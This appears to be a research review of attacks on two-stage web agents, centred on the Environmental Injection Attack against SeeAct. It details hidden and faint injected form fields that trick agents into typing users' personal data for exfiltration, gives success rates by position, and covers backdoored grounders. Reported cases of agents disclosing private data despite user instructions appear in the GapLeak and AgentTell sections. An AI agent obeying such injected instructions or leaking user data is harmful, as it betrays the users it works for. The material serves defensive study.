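# Security of two-stage multimodal web agents: how an attack on planning or grounding reaches the other stage

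## How a two-stage web agent works and what an attacker can reach

A web agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on websites for a user, such as comparing fares, filling in a form or adding an item to a shopping basket. A multimodal web agent works from a screenshot of the page, with or without the page's code. Some of these agents split each step of the work into two stages. The planning stage (the planner) looks at the screenshot and describes the next action in words. The grounding stage (the grounder) then turns that description into a click or keystroke on a specific element of the page.

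The user writes the task, but other people write the web pages, and someone who can alter what an agent reads may be able to alter what it does. The split between planning and grounding matters for security because the two stages often read different things. An attacker may therefore reach one stage directly and the other only through what that stage passes on. How much an attack on one stage affects the other depends on which information each stage receives.

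### SeeAct and the grounding problem

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, Ohio State University, January 2024) introduced SeeAct, later the target of the first privacy attack on agents of this kind. Earlier web agents mostly read HTML, the code in which developers write a page. The browser holds that code as a tree of elements, the DOM (document object model), which can contain elements that never appear on screen. HTML can also be very long. One example page in the SeeAct work had 423 elements and took 186,490 tokens as text, compared with 1,445 as an image.

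GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, could often say correctly from a screenshot what to do next. It was much worse at indicating which of several hundred page elements its answer referred to. Zheng and colleagues called this conversion from words to a page element "grounding" and tried three methods. In the first, the model gave the type and label of its target, and a search of the DOM looked for a match. This failed when an element had no text of its own. The second method drew numbered boxes on the screenshot and asked the model for a number. In the third, a small ranking model picked the 50 most likely elements, and GPT-4V chose among them in multiple-choice groups of 17, with each option written as HTML text. To estimate the upper limit on performance, human annotators read the model's descriptions and picked the intended elements.

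The comparison used 30 tasks from each of the three test splits of Mind2Web, a dataset of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. A step counted as successful only if both the element and the operation matched the recorded answer.

| Grounding method | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the element's type and label | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbered boxes on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
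| Multiple choice from HTML text | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human annotators | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Multiple choice was clearly the best grounding method, but it scored 20 to 32 points below human grounding. For the numbered boxes, among 100 sampled steps where the description was right and the grounding wrong, 54% of the errors came from GPT-4V inventing a box or label for an element that had none, and the other 46% from attaching the wrong label to the right box. The gap between multiple choice and human grounding was narrower on live websites, partly because the offline test recognises only one recorded path to each goal, while live sites usually allow several. Over 90 live tasks, SeeAct finished 37.8% with multiple choice and 51.1% with a human doing the grounding, while GPT-4 working from text alone finished 13.3%.

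These scores are now of historical interest, but the design choice behind them lasted longer. The planner used only a screenshot of the page, while the best grounding method also used the page's code in the second stage.

### What each stage reads and writes

Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, the study that first attacked SeeAct for private data, set out the two stages as functions. Let *T* be the user's task, *A* the list of actions so far, *h* the page's HTML and *i* the screenshot. The browser produces the screenshot by rendering the code, so *i* = φ(*h*). Marking a description in words with a tilde, the two stages are:

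Planner: (ẽ, õ, ṽ) = π₁(*i*, *T*, *A*)

Grounder: (*e*, *o*, *v*) = π₂(*i*, *h*, (ẽ, õ, ṽ), *T*, *A*)

Here *e* is the element, *o* the operation (click, type or select) and *v* the value to enter, if the operation needs one. The planner outputs an action description, which the grounder converts into something a browser can execute.

Liao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to book a flight from Columbus to Los Angeles on 15 May and includes an email address in the request. In an early step described in Liao's conference slides for *EIA* (2025), the planner writes that it needs to enter Columbus as the departure city, and the grounder chooses which text field to fill and what to type there. Some steps later, the agent reaches the email field.

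| At the email step | Planning stage | Grounding stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole request: route, date and email address | The same whole request |
| Past actions | Route and date already entered | The same list |
| Page | Screenshot only | Screenshot, plus HTML text for the candidate elements |
| From the other stage | Nothing new at this step | The action description |
| Output | A description: type the address into the email field | Element: the email input. Operation: type. Value: the address |

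Much of the later security research depends on the differences between these two columns. The planner never receives *h*, so an element that rendering leaves out of the picture cannot affect the description. The grounder receives both *h* and the full request, although at this step it needs only the email address from the request. The full request can contain several pieces of personal data (often abbreviated PII, for personally identifiable information), such as an address, a name or a card number, along with the context that links them.

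The two stages are also less separate than the equations suggest. In the prompts that Zheng and colleagues published, the stages are consecutive turns of one conversation with the same model. The first turn asks for the description. The second adds the HTML choices and asks for the element, the action and the value, so the model writes the value again at the grounding stage instead of ordinary code copying it. For Gemini Pro Vision, which accepted only single-turn conversations, the team merged the two turns. Because the stages are not separate systems, only the order in which text arrives protects the planner in SeeAct.

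The grounder can also influence the planner. Once the browser executes the grounder's choice, that action joins *A* and may change the page, and the planner reads both *A* and the page at the next step. For this reason, the survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's operation as a control loop and notes that weak grounding can distort later planning.

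### A grounder that sees only a picture and a phrase

Nine months after SeeAct, an overlapping team removed the HTML altogether. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, argued that page code is noisy, often incomplete and slow to process, and that an agent should work as people do, from what is on the screen. Their framework, SeeAct-V, keeps a general model as planner and hands the grounding to a separate specialist model, UGround. UGround receives the screenshot and a phrase describing one element, and it answers with a pair of pixel coordinates:

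(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*i*, ẽ)

UGround was trained on 10 million interface elements from 1.3 million screenshots, most of them of web pages. The training phrases described elements by their look, position or function, because planners use all three. At the email step of the flight booking, the phrase might be "the email field below the passenger's name". UGround returns a point, and the software clicks there and types the text supplied by the planner.

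The original UGround, a specialist model, was far better at locating elements on screen than the general models of the day. On ScreenSpot, a test of 1,272 single-step instructions across phone, desktop and web screens, it found the right element 73.3% of the time on average, against 16.2% for GPT-4 and 18.3% for GPT-4o. On recorded web tasks with GPT-4 as planner, it chose the correct element in 44.8% of steps, against 42.3% for SeeAct's multiple-choice method, which used the HTML. On live websites, SeeAct-V completed more tasks than an HTML-reading agent when GPT-4 did the planning (23.1% against 21.1%) but fewer when GPT-4o did (19.2% against 22.1%).

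Planning errors had also become the main cause of failure, according to samples of 60 failures that Gou and colleagues examined from each benchmark split. Most often, the planner described the wrong element and UGround then located that element.

The grounder in SeeAct-V receives much less information than the one in SeeAct, with no task, history or HTML. It cannot disclose an email address it never received, and it outputs only a location. If that location is wrong, the planner's text goes into the wrong field. Although the models don't receive HTML, the browser still uses the page's code to decide what receives a click at a given point. Chen and colleagues list clickjacking, in which one element catches a click meant for another, among the weaknesses of agents that act through raw clicks and keystrokes.

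### Single-stage agents, and who still divides the work

A single-stage agent uses one model call to turn the screenshot, the task and the past actions into an executable action, *a* = π(*i*, *T*, *A*). The model may write out some reasoning first, but no second stage depends on that text. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a benchmark of agents doing scientific work, tested the two-stage design with UGround, the grounding model behind SeeAct-V, and the single-stage design with UI-TARS, a ByteDance model that takes in screenshots and produces mouse and keyboard actions itself.

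In 2024, Liao and colleagues justified attacking SeeAct on the ground that one-stage agents completed far fewer tasks. That reasoning has since weakened. *OmegaUse* (2026), published in January, described many agents as modular but observed a growing shift toward single models, partly because errors build up from one module to the next. In April, *ClawGUI* (2026) divided work on longer tasks into pipelines that pair a grounding model with a commercial planner and unified models that do both jobs. In June, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) listed unified models including UI-TARS-2, AutoGLM, OpenCUA and MAI-UI. It gave speed as another reason for the shift, since each module and each exchange between modules adds delay.

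Benchmark results also support this. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 369 tasks on real computers, covering both web and desktop applications. At its release, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for the revised benchmark, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% as a single general model. The top entry, at 90.2%, was an "agentic framework" that could also run code. Xie and colleagues' project page defines such a framework as a workflow of one or more models, commonly one that plans and another that grounds, so the label alone does not show that a given entry splits the two. In November, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026), from a Huawei group, reported 93.5% without any split, using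 one fixed general model that looks at the screen, picks an action and checks the result in a single loop.

Single models now do very well, at least on desktop tasks, which fits poorly with Gou and colleagues' argument for modular design. They doubted that any single model, however large it became, could cover the peculiarities of every interface.

Some developers still separate planning from grounding when money is limited or privacy matters. Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, describe an Apple agent for iPhone apps that uses a separate model for each job. Its planner reads the task, the current screenshot, its earlier step plans with their reasoning, and the list of remaining goals it wrote at the previous step. Only the plan for the current step goes to the grounder, which returns an action type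 and coordinates. The team split the jobs to save money, since frontier models often cost several dollars per task and reinforcement learning is expensive. Grounding is a fairly fixed mapping that supervised training handles well, so the team could use reinforcement learning on the planner alone. With a planner of 8 billion parameters, the agent tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on one benchmark of real iPhone apps. *BiGrounder* (2026) separates the two jobs on Android through a prompt that forbids the planner to output coordinates, element numbers or executable calls and leaves these to a downstream model.

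The two stages may also be split because they run on different machines. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many systems plan on a remote server but do the grounding and execution locally. The remote planner then receives the user's screenshots, including any messages or account details they show, even without an attack.

The two-stage design is still in use in late 2026, but it is no longer the obvious choice for the strongest agents. Most recent examples run on phones and desktops, so they are weaker evidence about agents built only for the web.

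### Three kinds of attacker

Most attacks on these agents are forms of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text or images in content the agent will read later, such as a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker. In a direct injection, someone types a manipulative instruction to the model. Chen and colleagues call the agent's input "mixed-trust" by default because the user's instructions, ordinary page content and hostile text may all arrive in the same stream.

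Liao and colleagues consider two ways an attacker could get material onto the page. A malicious developer could add it during routine maintenance, or an honest developer could unknowingly import it with a contaminated software library. Liao and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's task or the actions so far. On the airline's site, the attacker can guess that somebody will enter an email address, but not whose it is or where that person is flying.

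One kind of attacker changes HTML that the screen does not show, so the code *h* changes while the screenshot *i* stays the same or nearly the same. In SeeAct, the change reaches the grounder but not the planner, which writes the same description as it would for a clean page. The first privacy attack on SeeAct worked this way. Neither model in SeeAct-V reads the altered code, nor does a single-stage agent that uses only screenshots. However, newer designs have not eliminated the danger. Chen and colleagues distinguish agents that rely on the DOM or accessibility data, agents that use a parser to recover structure from the image, end-to-end visual agents, and hybrids that use page structure when it is available. The first group and the hybrids can still read text that no user sees.

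A second attacker changes visible pixels, which can affect every design discussed so far because they all take the screenshot as input. In a two-stage agent, the change reaches the grounder both through the image and through what the planner writes after processing it. This attack may also require less access. Marketplace sellers routinely upload product photos, and Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which manipulated item images changed what an agent set out to do. However, a person watching the screen may notice the change. The two routes can also overlap. If someone adds visible text through the page's code, both *h* and *i* change, and a grounder that reads HTML receives the text in both forms.

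The third attacker tampers with one of the models, π₁ or π₂, instead of a page. The usual method is a backdoor, which uses training data to plant behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Early examples, which Liao and colleagues cite, used fine-tuning to make web agents buy the wrong product. During the booking, this attacker needs no control of the airline's site beyond getting the trigger in front of the model. Splitting the agent gives this attacker another component to target. UGround's developers released it publicly and designed it to work with many planners, so a corrupted copy could end up in many agents. Researchers have since demonstrated poisoned grounding models.

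### Leaking data and redirecting an action

An attacker's goal is separate from how the attacker gets in. Some attacks leak data by making the agent put the user's information where the attacker can read it. Others redirect an action, so that the agent clicks, buys or submits something other than what the user asked for. Redirecting an action doesn't require the attacker to learn anything about the user.

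In the flight booking, the agent could leak the user's email by typing the correct address into an extra field that the attacker controls. Only the element *e* has to change, and the operation and value can stay as the planner described them, so this leak is a natural target for someone who can influence only the grounder. A redirection might make the agent select a more expensive fare. The attacker could corrupt the grounder's choice of element, or get the planner to describe the wrong fare, which an accurate grounder would then click.

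Liao and colleagues distinguish the theft of one item of personal data from the theft of the full request. Attackers have long stolen single items on the web, using hostile scripts on compromised pages to record what people type into the fields. A user gives the full request to the agent and never types it into the page, so conventional attacks on web forms can collect it only if the agent writes it there. For that to happen, the value *v* has to change from an email address to the whole instruction, including the route and the travel date. SeeAct supplies *T* to both stages, so both have the information needed to write it.

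A user may notice a redirected booking because the fare is wrong. A leak can leave the booking intact, and Liao and colleagues required their attack to let the agent finish the user's task as normal, because a user who sees the task fail may become suspicious and stop using the site.

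## Hidden page elements that mislead grounding: how personal data leaks

In the flight booking, the user's email address leaks if the agent types it into the wrong field. Liao and colleagues built an attack that exploits this, the Environmental Injection Attack (EIA), which they first posted in September 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The "environment" is the web page where the agent is working, and the attacker adapts the injected material to fit that page. The attack targeted SeeAct, whose grounder reads page code that its planner never receives.

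### What the attacker controls

The attacker alters the page's code, either as a rogue developer or through a contaminated software library. To show that libraries do get contaminated, Liao and colleagues cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library common on Linux, which went unnoticed for some time. The attacker doesn't know the user's task, which must still finish normally, but can spend any amount of effort fitting the added code to the page.

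EIA requires changing a page's code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, place it among attacks that require a developer's or administrator's control of the site, an assumption they consider often unrealistic. They instead study attackers who can only upload content as regular users, and a regular user cannot add a hidden field to an airline's booking form. On phones, according to *MobileProbe* (2026), Android keeps apps separate enough that an outsider without special privileges has little chance of injecting invisible HTML. EIA is therefore mainly a danger on compromised websites, and much less of one on sound websites where strangers can post.

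### How the email address leaks

Suppose the agent has entered the route and date and reached the passenger page. The attacker has added a field to the code near the real email field and set its opacity to zero. The browser reserves space for the field but does not draw it, so the altered code *h*\* produces almost the same screenshot as before: φ(*h*\*) ≈ *i*.

The planner reads the screenshot, the task and the past actions, and correctly writes that the next step is to type the address into the email field. The grounder then receives this description together with the HTML text of the candidate elements, and two of those elements now fit. If it picks the wrong one, the result is:

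(*e*\*, *o*, *v*) = π₂(*i*, *h*\*, (ẽ, õ, ṽ), *T*, *A*)

Here *e*\* is the attacker's field, while the operation *o* and the value *v* are what the planner intended. The agent types the user's real address into this invisible field. Shortly after the typing stops, a script on the page sends the text to an outside server and then removes the field. The address leaks even if nobody presses a submit button.

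The planner's accuracy helps the attacker, because a wrong description could have corrupted the stolen value. But it also limits what the attacker can steal. Liao and colleagues never obtained the full request with invisible elements alone, because the planner kept describing the ordinary value for each field.

Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, explain why SeeAct's grounder has such difficulty with a duplicate field. The grounder chooses from a lettered list of elements written as HTML text. When the list contains two email fields, the model can only compare their names and labels, and an odd name or superfluous label could also be the work of a careless but honest developer. Only the real field is drawn on the screenshot, so matching entries to boxes would identify it, but nothing in the list links an entry to a particular box. Yang and colleagues conclude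 that the agent should refuse both fields, and in their own tests of the attack they counted "none of the other options" as a correct answer.

### Form injection and mirror injection

Liao and colleagues tried two ways of making the extra field fit in with the page. Both use a short instruction, worded like ordinary help text, that presents the field as the right place to enter the personal data.

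Form injection adds a small new form to the page. The instruction goes either into the form's text or into an accessibility label, which screen readers announce but sighted users do not see. Mirror injection copies the real field, including its styling and naming conventions, and adds the instruction as a label. This also works on pages that collect data without an HTML form. The copy differs from the original only in the added label, so it is harder to spot than a new form that doesn't match the rest of the code.

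The ranking model must also shortlist the injected field before SeeAct's grounder can choose it. Close resemblance to the real field may help with shortlisting too, although Liao and colleagues did not measure that step separately.

### The test and its results

The test cases came from Mind2Web, the dataset of recorded web tasks that Zheng and colleagues used to evaluate SeeAct. GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged the steps that involved personal data, and the researchers checked each one by hand and discarded poor examples. This left 177 action steps, which used saved copies of real websites and fictitious personal details. For each step, the team restored the page to the state it would have reached after the earlier actions. A script then inserted a malicious element at one of eight positions.

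An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the injected element and typed a value more than 95% similar to the correct one. The team also measured normal step success, which is how often the agent chose the right element, operation and value on the clean page. They ran SeeAct with GPT-4V and two open Llava models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The attack columns below give averages over the eight positions, except the last column, which gives the best single result.

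| Model | Normal step success | Form injection (text) | Form injection (label) | Mirror injection | Highest attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 45% | 44% | 38% | 70% |
| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 55% | 35% | 22% | 18% | 49% |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 10% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 16% |

The 70% result came from mirror injection directly above the real field, but averaged over all positions, mirror injection was the least successful method with every model. An attacker who can choose any position would do best to copy the field, while one with less choice would do better to add a new form. With GPT-4V and mirror injection, the attack worked about equally well across website types and categories of personal data.

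These figures show that the smallest model leaked little because it could rarely complete the task, a narrower conclusion than Liao and colleagues' inference that more capable models are also more vulnerable. To leak an address, an agent has to work out that the page needs one and then type it correctly, and the smallest model rarely managed this even on a clean page. Its highest attack rate was above its normal success rate, while for the two larger models the highest attack rate was about nine tenths of normal success. Nothing in the results suggests that the smallest model was better at spotting the false field.

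### Why position matters

Liao and colleagues describe positions relative to the real field in the DOM tree. "Above" means earlier in the code, and a "level" is one layer of nesting. The first three columns of figures are for GPT-4V, and the last is the average across all three models and all methods.

| Position of the injected element | Form (text) | Form (label) | Mirror | All models and methods |
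|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | 46% | 55% | 44% | 24% |
| Two levels above | 42% | 52% | 53% | 32% |
| One level above | 52% | 58% | 61% | 36% |
| Directly above | 67% | 55% | 70% | 39% |
| Directly below | 66% | 40% | 25% | 23% |
| One level below | 40% | 40% | 28% | 21% |
| Two levels below | 33% | 37% | 21% | 18% |
| Bottom of the page | 12% | 18% | 4% | 6% |

An element usually worked better near the real field than far from it, and better above it than below it. Liao and colleagues attribute the second pattern partly to the model's bias towards the first suitable option it reads. The results for mirror injection, where the two fields were nearly identical, fit this explanation well. Moving the copy from just above the original to just below it cut the success rate from 70% to 25%. But a form with the instruction in its text worked about equally well on either side of the real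 field, at 67% and 66%. Reading order seems to matter most when little else distinguishes the two fields.

Not every agent shows this preference for earlier elements. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) examined social engineering through malicious form fields, where an attacker uses a plausible pretext to trick the agent. The agent Agent-E fell for fields at the end of a form 60% of the time and fields at the start 52% of the time. The paper's explanation is that agents treat the last field as a natural final step. An eight-point gap in a test of 100 tasks could easily be chance, but it does not support a general rule that earlier placement works better for the attacker.

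### Whether anyone would notice

Liao and colleagues examined the agent's next action to see whether the leak had disturbed the user's task. With GPT-4V, that action was still normal after nearly every successful attack. Removing the injected field probably helped, since this restored the page before the agent looked at it again.

This test covers only one step. After the leak, the agent's history records the address as entered, but the real email field is still empty. An agent that moved on to the next field would pass the test, but the airline's site might later reject the incomplete form. The agent could then go back and fill in the real field, completing the booking, or it could get stuck. Only a test of whole tasks on working websites could show which would happen, and Liao and colleagues list the lack of one among their limitations.

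They also submitted the altered pages to VirusTotal, an online malware scanner, which flagged none of them. They say this is because such tools look for malicious code, whereas EIA adds harmless-looking natural language. That explains why the scanner missed the instruction, but not why it missed the script that sends the typed text to an outside server. Without a comparison page containing an ordinary data-stealing script, it is hard to know whether the scanner missed something specific to attacks on agents or would have missed any small script of this type.

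A person watching the screen has a better chance of noticing the injection, at least when the attacker has been careless. The automatic insertion sometimes left a white gap above the real field, because an invisible element still takes up space. Liao and colleagues therefore also prepared five pages on which the injection was almost impossible to see. Four of these needed only a suitable choice of position. On the fifth, from the video game retailer GameStop, they adjusted the position and size by hand. SeeAct leaked the personal data on four of the five pages. Five pages are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack can still work when it is well hidden.

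Liao and colleagues doubt that keyword filters would work, because legitimate forms also contain instructions about what to type where. They found that a warning in the agent's system prompt made almost no difference. They also object to discarding every element with zero opacity, because many legitimate elements start out invisible and fade into view, and removing them could break the site.

This last objection is weaker if the filter changes only the list of elements given to the grounder and leaves the page alone. An element that fades into view would then join the list at the next step. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a similar browser defence, which reads each element's computed style, including its opacity and display settings, and compares what the browser draws with what the DOM contains. This check targets the fully invisible form of EIA. The prototype focuses on opacity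 and font size, so an attacker might still hide text by giving it almost the same colour as its background.

### Would an ordinary script do the same?

An attacker who can add a field and a script to a page can also add a script that reads the real email field. That script would work equally well when the agent fills in the form correctly, so it is unclear why the attacker would bother to deceive the agent.

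Liao and colleagues accept that ordinary web attacks can steal single items of personal data under the same threat model. They reply that such attacks cannot reach the user's full request, which nobody types into the page, and that similar injections could make an agent do other things, such as buy the wrong item. This is a good reason to study injections against agents, but it does not make the 70% result a practical threat. EIA needs both a working script and a deceived agent, and even its best configuration failed to deceive the agent on 30% of steps, whereas a conventional script does not need to deceive the agent. If the attacker is the site's own operator, an email address typed into the real field reaches them without any attack. For a single email address, then, EIA matters mostly as a demonstration that altered code can misdirect the grounder while the planner works correctly.

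The objection is weaker against attacks that obtain information the user never meant to enter. EIA, by Liao and colleagues, assumes that the user has given the agent only what the task requires, so the agent shares appropriate data with the wrong recipient. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share data they should not have used. The attacker operates the website and controls only a visible form, with no hidden elements and no instructions to abandon the user's task. The form asks for something the user did not supply. During a product return, for example, the user might give the agent only the item, the purchase date and the reason, but the agent can also reach the order history and payment details through the logged-in account. While searching for the missing answer, the agent finds other private data, and help text beside the optional fields encourages it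 to submit some of that data as well.

Cheong and colleagues tested three agent frameworks with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%, and fell by more than half when the form no longer asked for missing information. Some of the leaked data was about other people, such as travelling companions. A careful human user would have left the fields blank, so a script that records typing could not have collected this data from them.

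Cheong and colleagues propose checking each field just before submission and removing whatever the user did not authorise. This eliminated over 96% of these disclosures. The check would probably come too late against EIA, because its script sends the text as soon as the typing stops.

### Later tests on newer models

In 2024, Liao and colleagues wrote that their attack posed no immediate threat because web agents were not yet ready for everyday use. Agents are now commercial products, but few researchers have repeated the test, and the models it used are long out of date.

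In the closest replication, Yang and colleagues ran SeeAct with GPT-4o on nearly the same steps and placed the hidden element directly above the real field. The agent leaked less than it had with GPT-4V, even though it got more steps right on clean pages (87.7%).

| Hidden element directly above the real field | GPT-4V (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Form injection (text) | 67% | 41.5% |
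| Form injection (label) | 55% | 42.7% |
| Mirror injection | 70% | 42.7% |

These results are evidence against the idea that vulnerability simply rises with capability. If the grounder picked at random between two matching fields on the steps it would otherwise get right, it would leak the data about 44% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o may have paid little attention to the false instruction and been unable to tell the fields apart, as Yang and colleagues' account of the lettered list would predict. If so, a model that became better at ignoring suspicious instructions would still leak often, as long as it had to choose between indistinguishable entries. GPT-4V chose the false field much more often than chance, so the instruction, the reading order or both must have influenced it.

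Some more recent papers compare against a method they call "EIA", but they tested something different. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, report attack success rates of 1.8% to 5.5% on SeeAct with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out the change to the DOM, so the page had no false field, and they counted an attack as successful when the agent selected the action and page component the attacker had chosen. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, use the name for instructions tailored to a page and aimed at coding agents. These worked in 23.2% of scenarios against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and in 48.2% against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. Neither paper's figures measure how often a current model would type an email address into a hidden duplicate field.

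It is also unclear whether a single-stage agent that sees both the page's structure and a screenshot would notice that a field is missing from the screenshot. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site, injections succeeded in 9 of 104 trials when the agent read only the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page's elements, and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The screenshot gave no measurable protection, but these injections tried to redirect the task, and the agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks even without an attack.

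At least one current product has a related weakness in how it identifies elements. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates an attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, in which text on a page imitates the identifiers the agent uses for page elements. The text enters the page summary that the model receives and can redirect a click. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission before clicking, but its dialog named only the website, not the element it would click.

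## Why the full request stayed private until planning was attacked too

A hidden duplicate field could capture the user's email address because SeeAct's grounder had to choose between two fields that both matched the planner's description. To capture the full request the same way, Liao and colleagues rewrote the instruction in their injected elements to ask the agent to type out its whole task. As long as the elements stayed invisible, the attack success rate was zero at all eight positions on the page and with all three models.

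The full request may have stayed private because SeeAct's two-stage design prevents it from reaching the page, or because the models happened not to disclose it in these trials. Only a limit built into the design would still protect the request against a better attack.

### What the zero measures

Liao and colleagues kept their 95% similarity test, now with the full request as the text to match. They also calculated a looser rate, which counts every trial in which the agent chose the injected field, whatever it typed there. The two rates are related as follows:

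attack success rate = P(agent chooses the injected field) × P(agent types the full request, given that choice)

With invisible elements, the agents chose the injected field in some trials. The success rate for stealing the full request was still zero because the attack could change where the agents typed but not what they typed.

A trial that failed by this measure could still leak data. If the agent chose the injected field and typed the email address there, the script on the page would send the attacker that address, though not the full request. Liao and colleagues do not report what the agents typed in these trials, but their explanation of the failure implies that the agents usually typed the ordinary value.

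The 95% threshold also excludes partial leaks. The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. If an agent typed an unbroken stretch of *k* characters from a request of *n* characters, the score would be 2*k*/(*k* + *n*), which exceeds 0.95 only when *k* is more than about 90% of *n*. An agent that typed the route and the date but left out the email address would probably have counted as leaking nothing. Liao and colleagues reasonably picked this threshold because it coped well with differences in spacing, but the result of zero rules out only nearly complete leaks.

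### The grounder had the request and did not type it

Liao and colleagues say the attack never leaked the full request because planning comes before grounding. The planner's input looks normal, so it describes the ordinary value, and the grounder mostly follows that description. The injected instruction is unrelated to the current step, and nothing in the description supports it.

This account fits an attack that changed which field the agent filled but not what it typed. At the email step, two fields on the page match the description, but the description specifies only one value. A grounder that follows the description can therefore choose the wrong field, but would still type only the email address.

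However, the grounder also had the full request, because it too receives the user's task *T*. The grounding prompt published by Zheng and colleagues first has the model restate its target element, the element's location and the operation. The model then reads the HTML options and writes its answer, including the value. Restating the plan probably makes the model more likely to follow it, but the model could still write the full request on the value line, and no other part of SeeAct would stop it.

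The request therefore stayed private because of how the models behaved. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to follow the planner, and that tendency can change with a different model or prompt, or a more persuasive instruction.

### What would make the limit a real one

A grounder that never receives the task cannot disclose it. In SeeAct, withholding the task would require giving the grounder a fresh conversation containing only the planner's final description, as UGround has when it turns a screenshot and a phrase into coordinates. Deleting *T* from the second prompt would not be enough. By the email step, the list of past actions already contains the route and the date, and the planner's description supplies the address, so a grounder with both could reconstruct most of the request. The planner's full answer also stays in the conversation that both stages share. It is much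 longer than the three items in the equations, because Zheng and colleagues' prompt tells the model to go through each past action and its purpose before describing the next one.

Let *d* stand for that description, (ẽ, õ, ṽ), and let *y* be the output of a grounder that receives only the screenshot, the code and *d*. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives a limit:

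I(*T*; *y* | *i*, *h*\*) ≤ I(*T*; *d* | *i*, *h*\*)

I(*T*; *y*) measures how much *y* reveals about the task, and the terms after the bar are what the attacker already has. However well the hidden code is written, the grounder's output cannot reveal more about the task than the planner put into the description. At the email step, the description contains little more than the email address. This limit does not apply to SeeAct's own grounder, which receives *T* directly.

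This limit applies to one step at a time. Over the whole booking, the agent types the route, the date and the address into the airline's forms, and a compromised site can collect them one by one. An isolated grounder mainly protects details that the user gives the agent but the agent never types into a form, such as their maximum price or the reason for the trip.

Another option would leave the task in the grounder's prompt but have ordinary code copy the value from the planner's description. Zheng and colleagues observed that simple string parsing recovers the operation and the value from that description reasonably well, and that finding the element is the hard part. The grounder would then only choose an element, so hidden text could not make it type anything the planner had not written.

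Even then, a grounder that has been given the task could reveal a little of it through which element it picks. A choice among SeeAct's 50 shortlisted elements can carry at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. That is far too little for an email address, but enough to show which of several price bands the user's budget falls into.

Agents give away private facts through their choices, even when nobody attacks them. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents learned a fact about the user on one website and then carried out a task on another. In one scenario, the agent read that the user belonged to a trade union and later registered them for a community event. The event site offered registration through the union or without any organisation, and both options completed the task. The user had told the agent not to give websites personal details.

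Across six models, agents that had read the private fact chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions, and in 90.3% for the union example. Liao and colleagues' measure would not detect such a leak, because the agent types nothing. Isolating the grounder would not prevent it, because the planner in a two-stage agent would normally decide which option to take.

### Relaxed-EIA makes the instruction visible to the planner

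To influence the planner, Liao and colleagues had to put the instruction in the screenshot. In a variant called Relaxed-EIA, they raised the opacity of the injected form from zero to 20%, a level they chose by trial so that a model could read the text but a person might overlook it. The browser now draws the text, so the screenshot becomes *i*\* = φ(*h*\*), and the planner's output can change with it:

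(ẽ\*, õ\*, ṽ\*) = π₁(*i*\*, *T*, *A*)

When the attack works, ṽ\* is the full request instead of the email address. The grounder follows this description as it would any other and types the route, the date and the address into the attacker's field.

With GPT-4V, Relaxed-EIA leaked the full request in up to 16% of steps. The attack worked best two levels below the real field, although success varied little among the six closest positions. With both Llava models, the rate stayed at zero.

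If the test covered all 177 steps, 16% is about 28 leaks, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 11% to 22%. Chance may have raised the figure slightly, since it is the highest of eight, but it is still strong evidence that the instruction could work. The hidden version given to the grounder produced no leaks in 177 steps, which suggests a true rate below about 1.7%. A badly written instruction therefore cannot fully explain that earlier result.

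Liao and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4V's greater skill at reading text in images and following instructions. The results for the larger Llava model partly support this, because it leaked single items in 35% of steps when the instruction was text in the page's code. It could therefore follow injected text that was easy to read. But copying a whole request almost exactly is harder than typing one address, and a model that summarised the request would have scored zero. Testing whether the Llava models could read the faint text at all would have helped to separate these causes.

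Making the text visible only slightly increased how often the agent chose the injected field. Even at the best position, the agent leaked the full request in only some of those cases. The visible text therefore mostly changed what the agent typed, as expected if the planner largely determines the value and the grounder largely determines the element.

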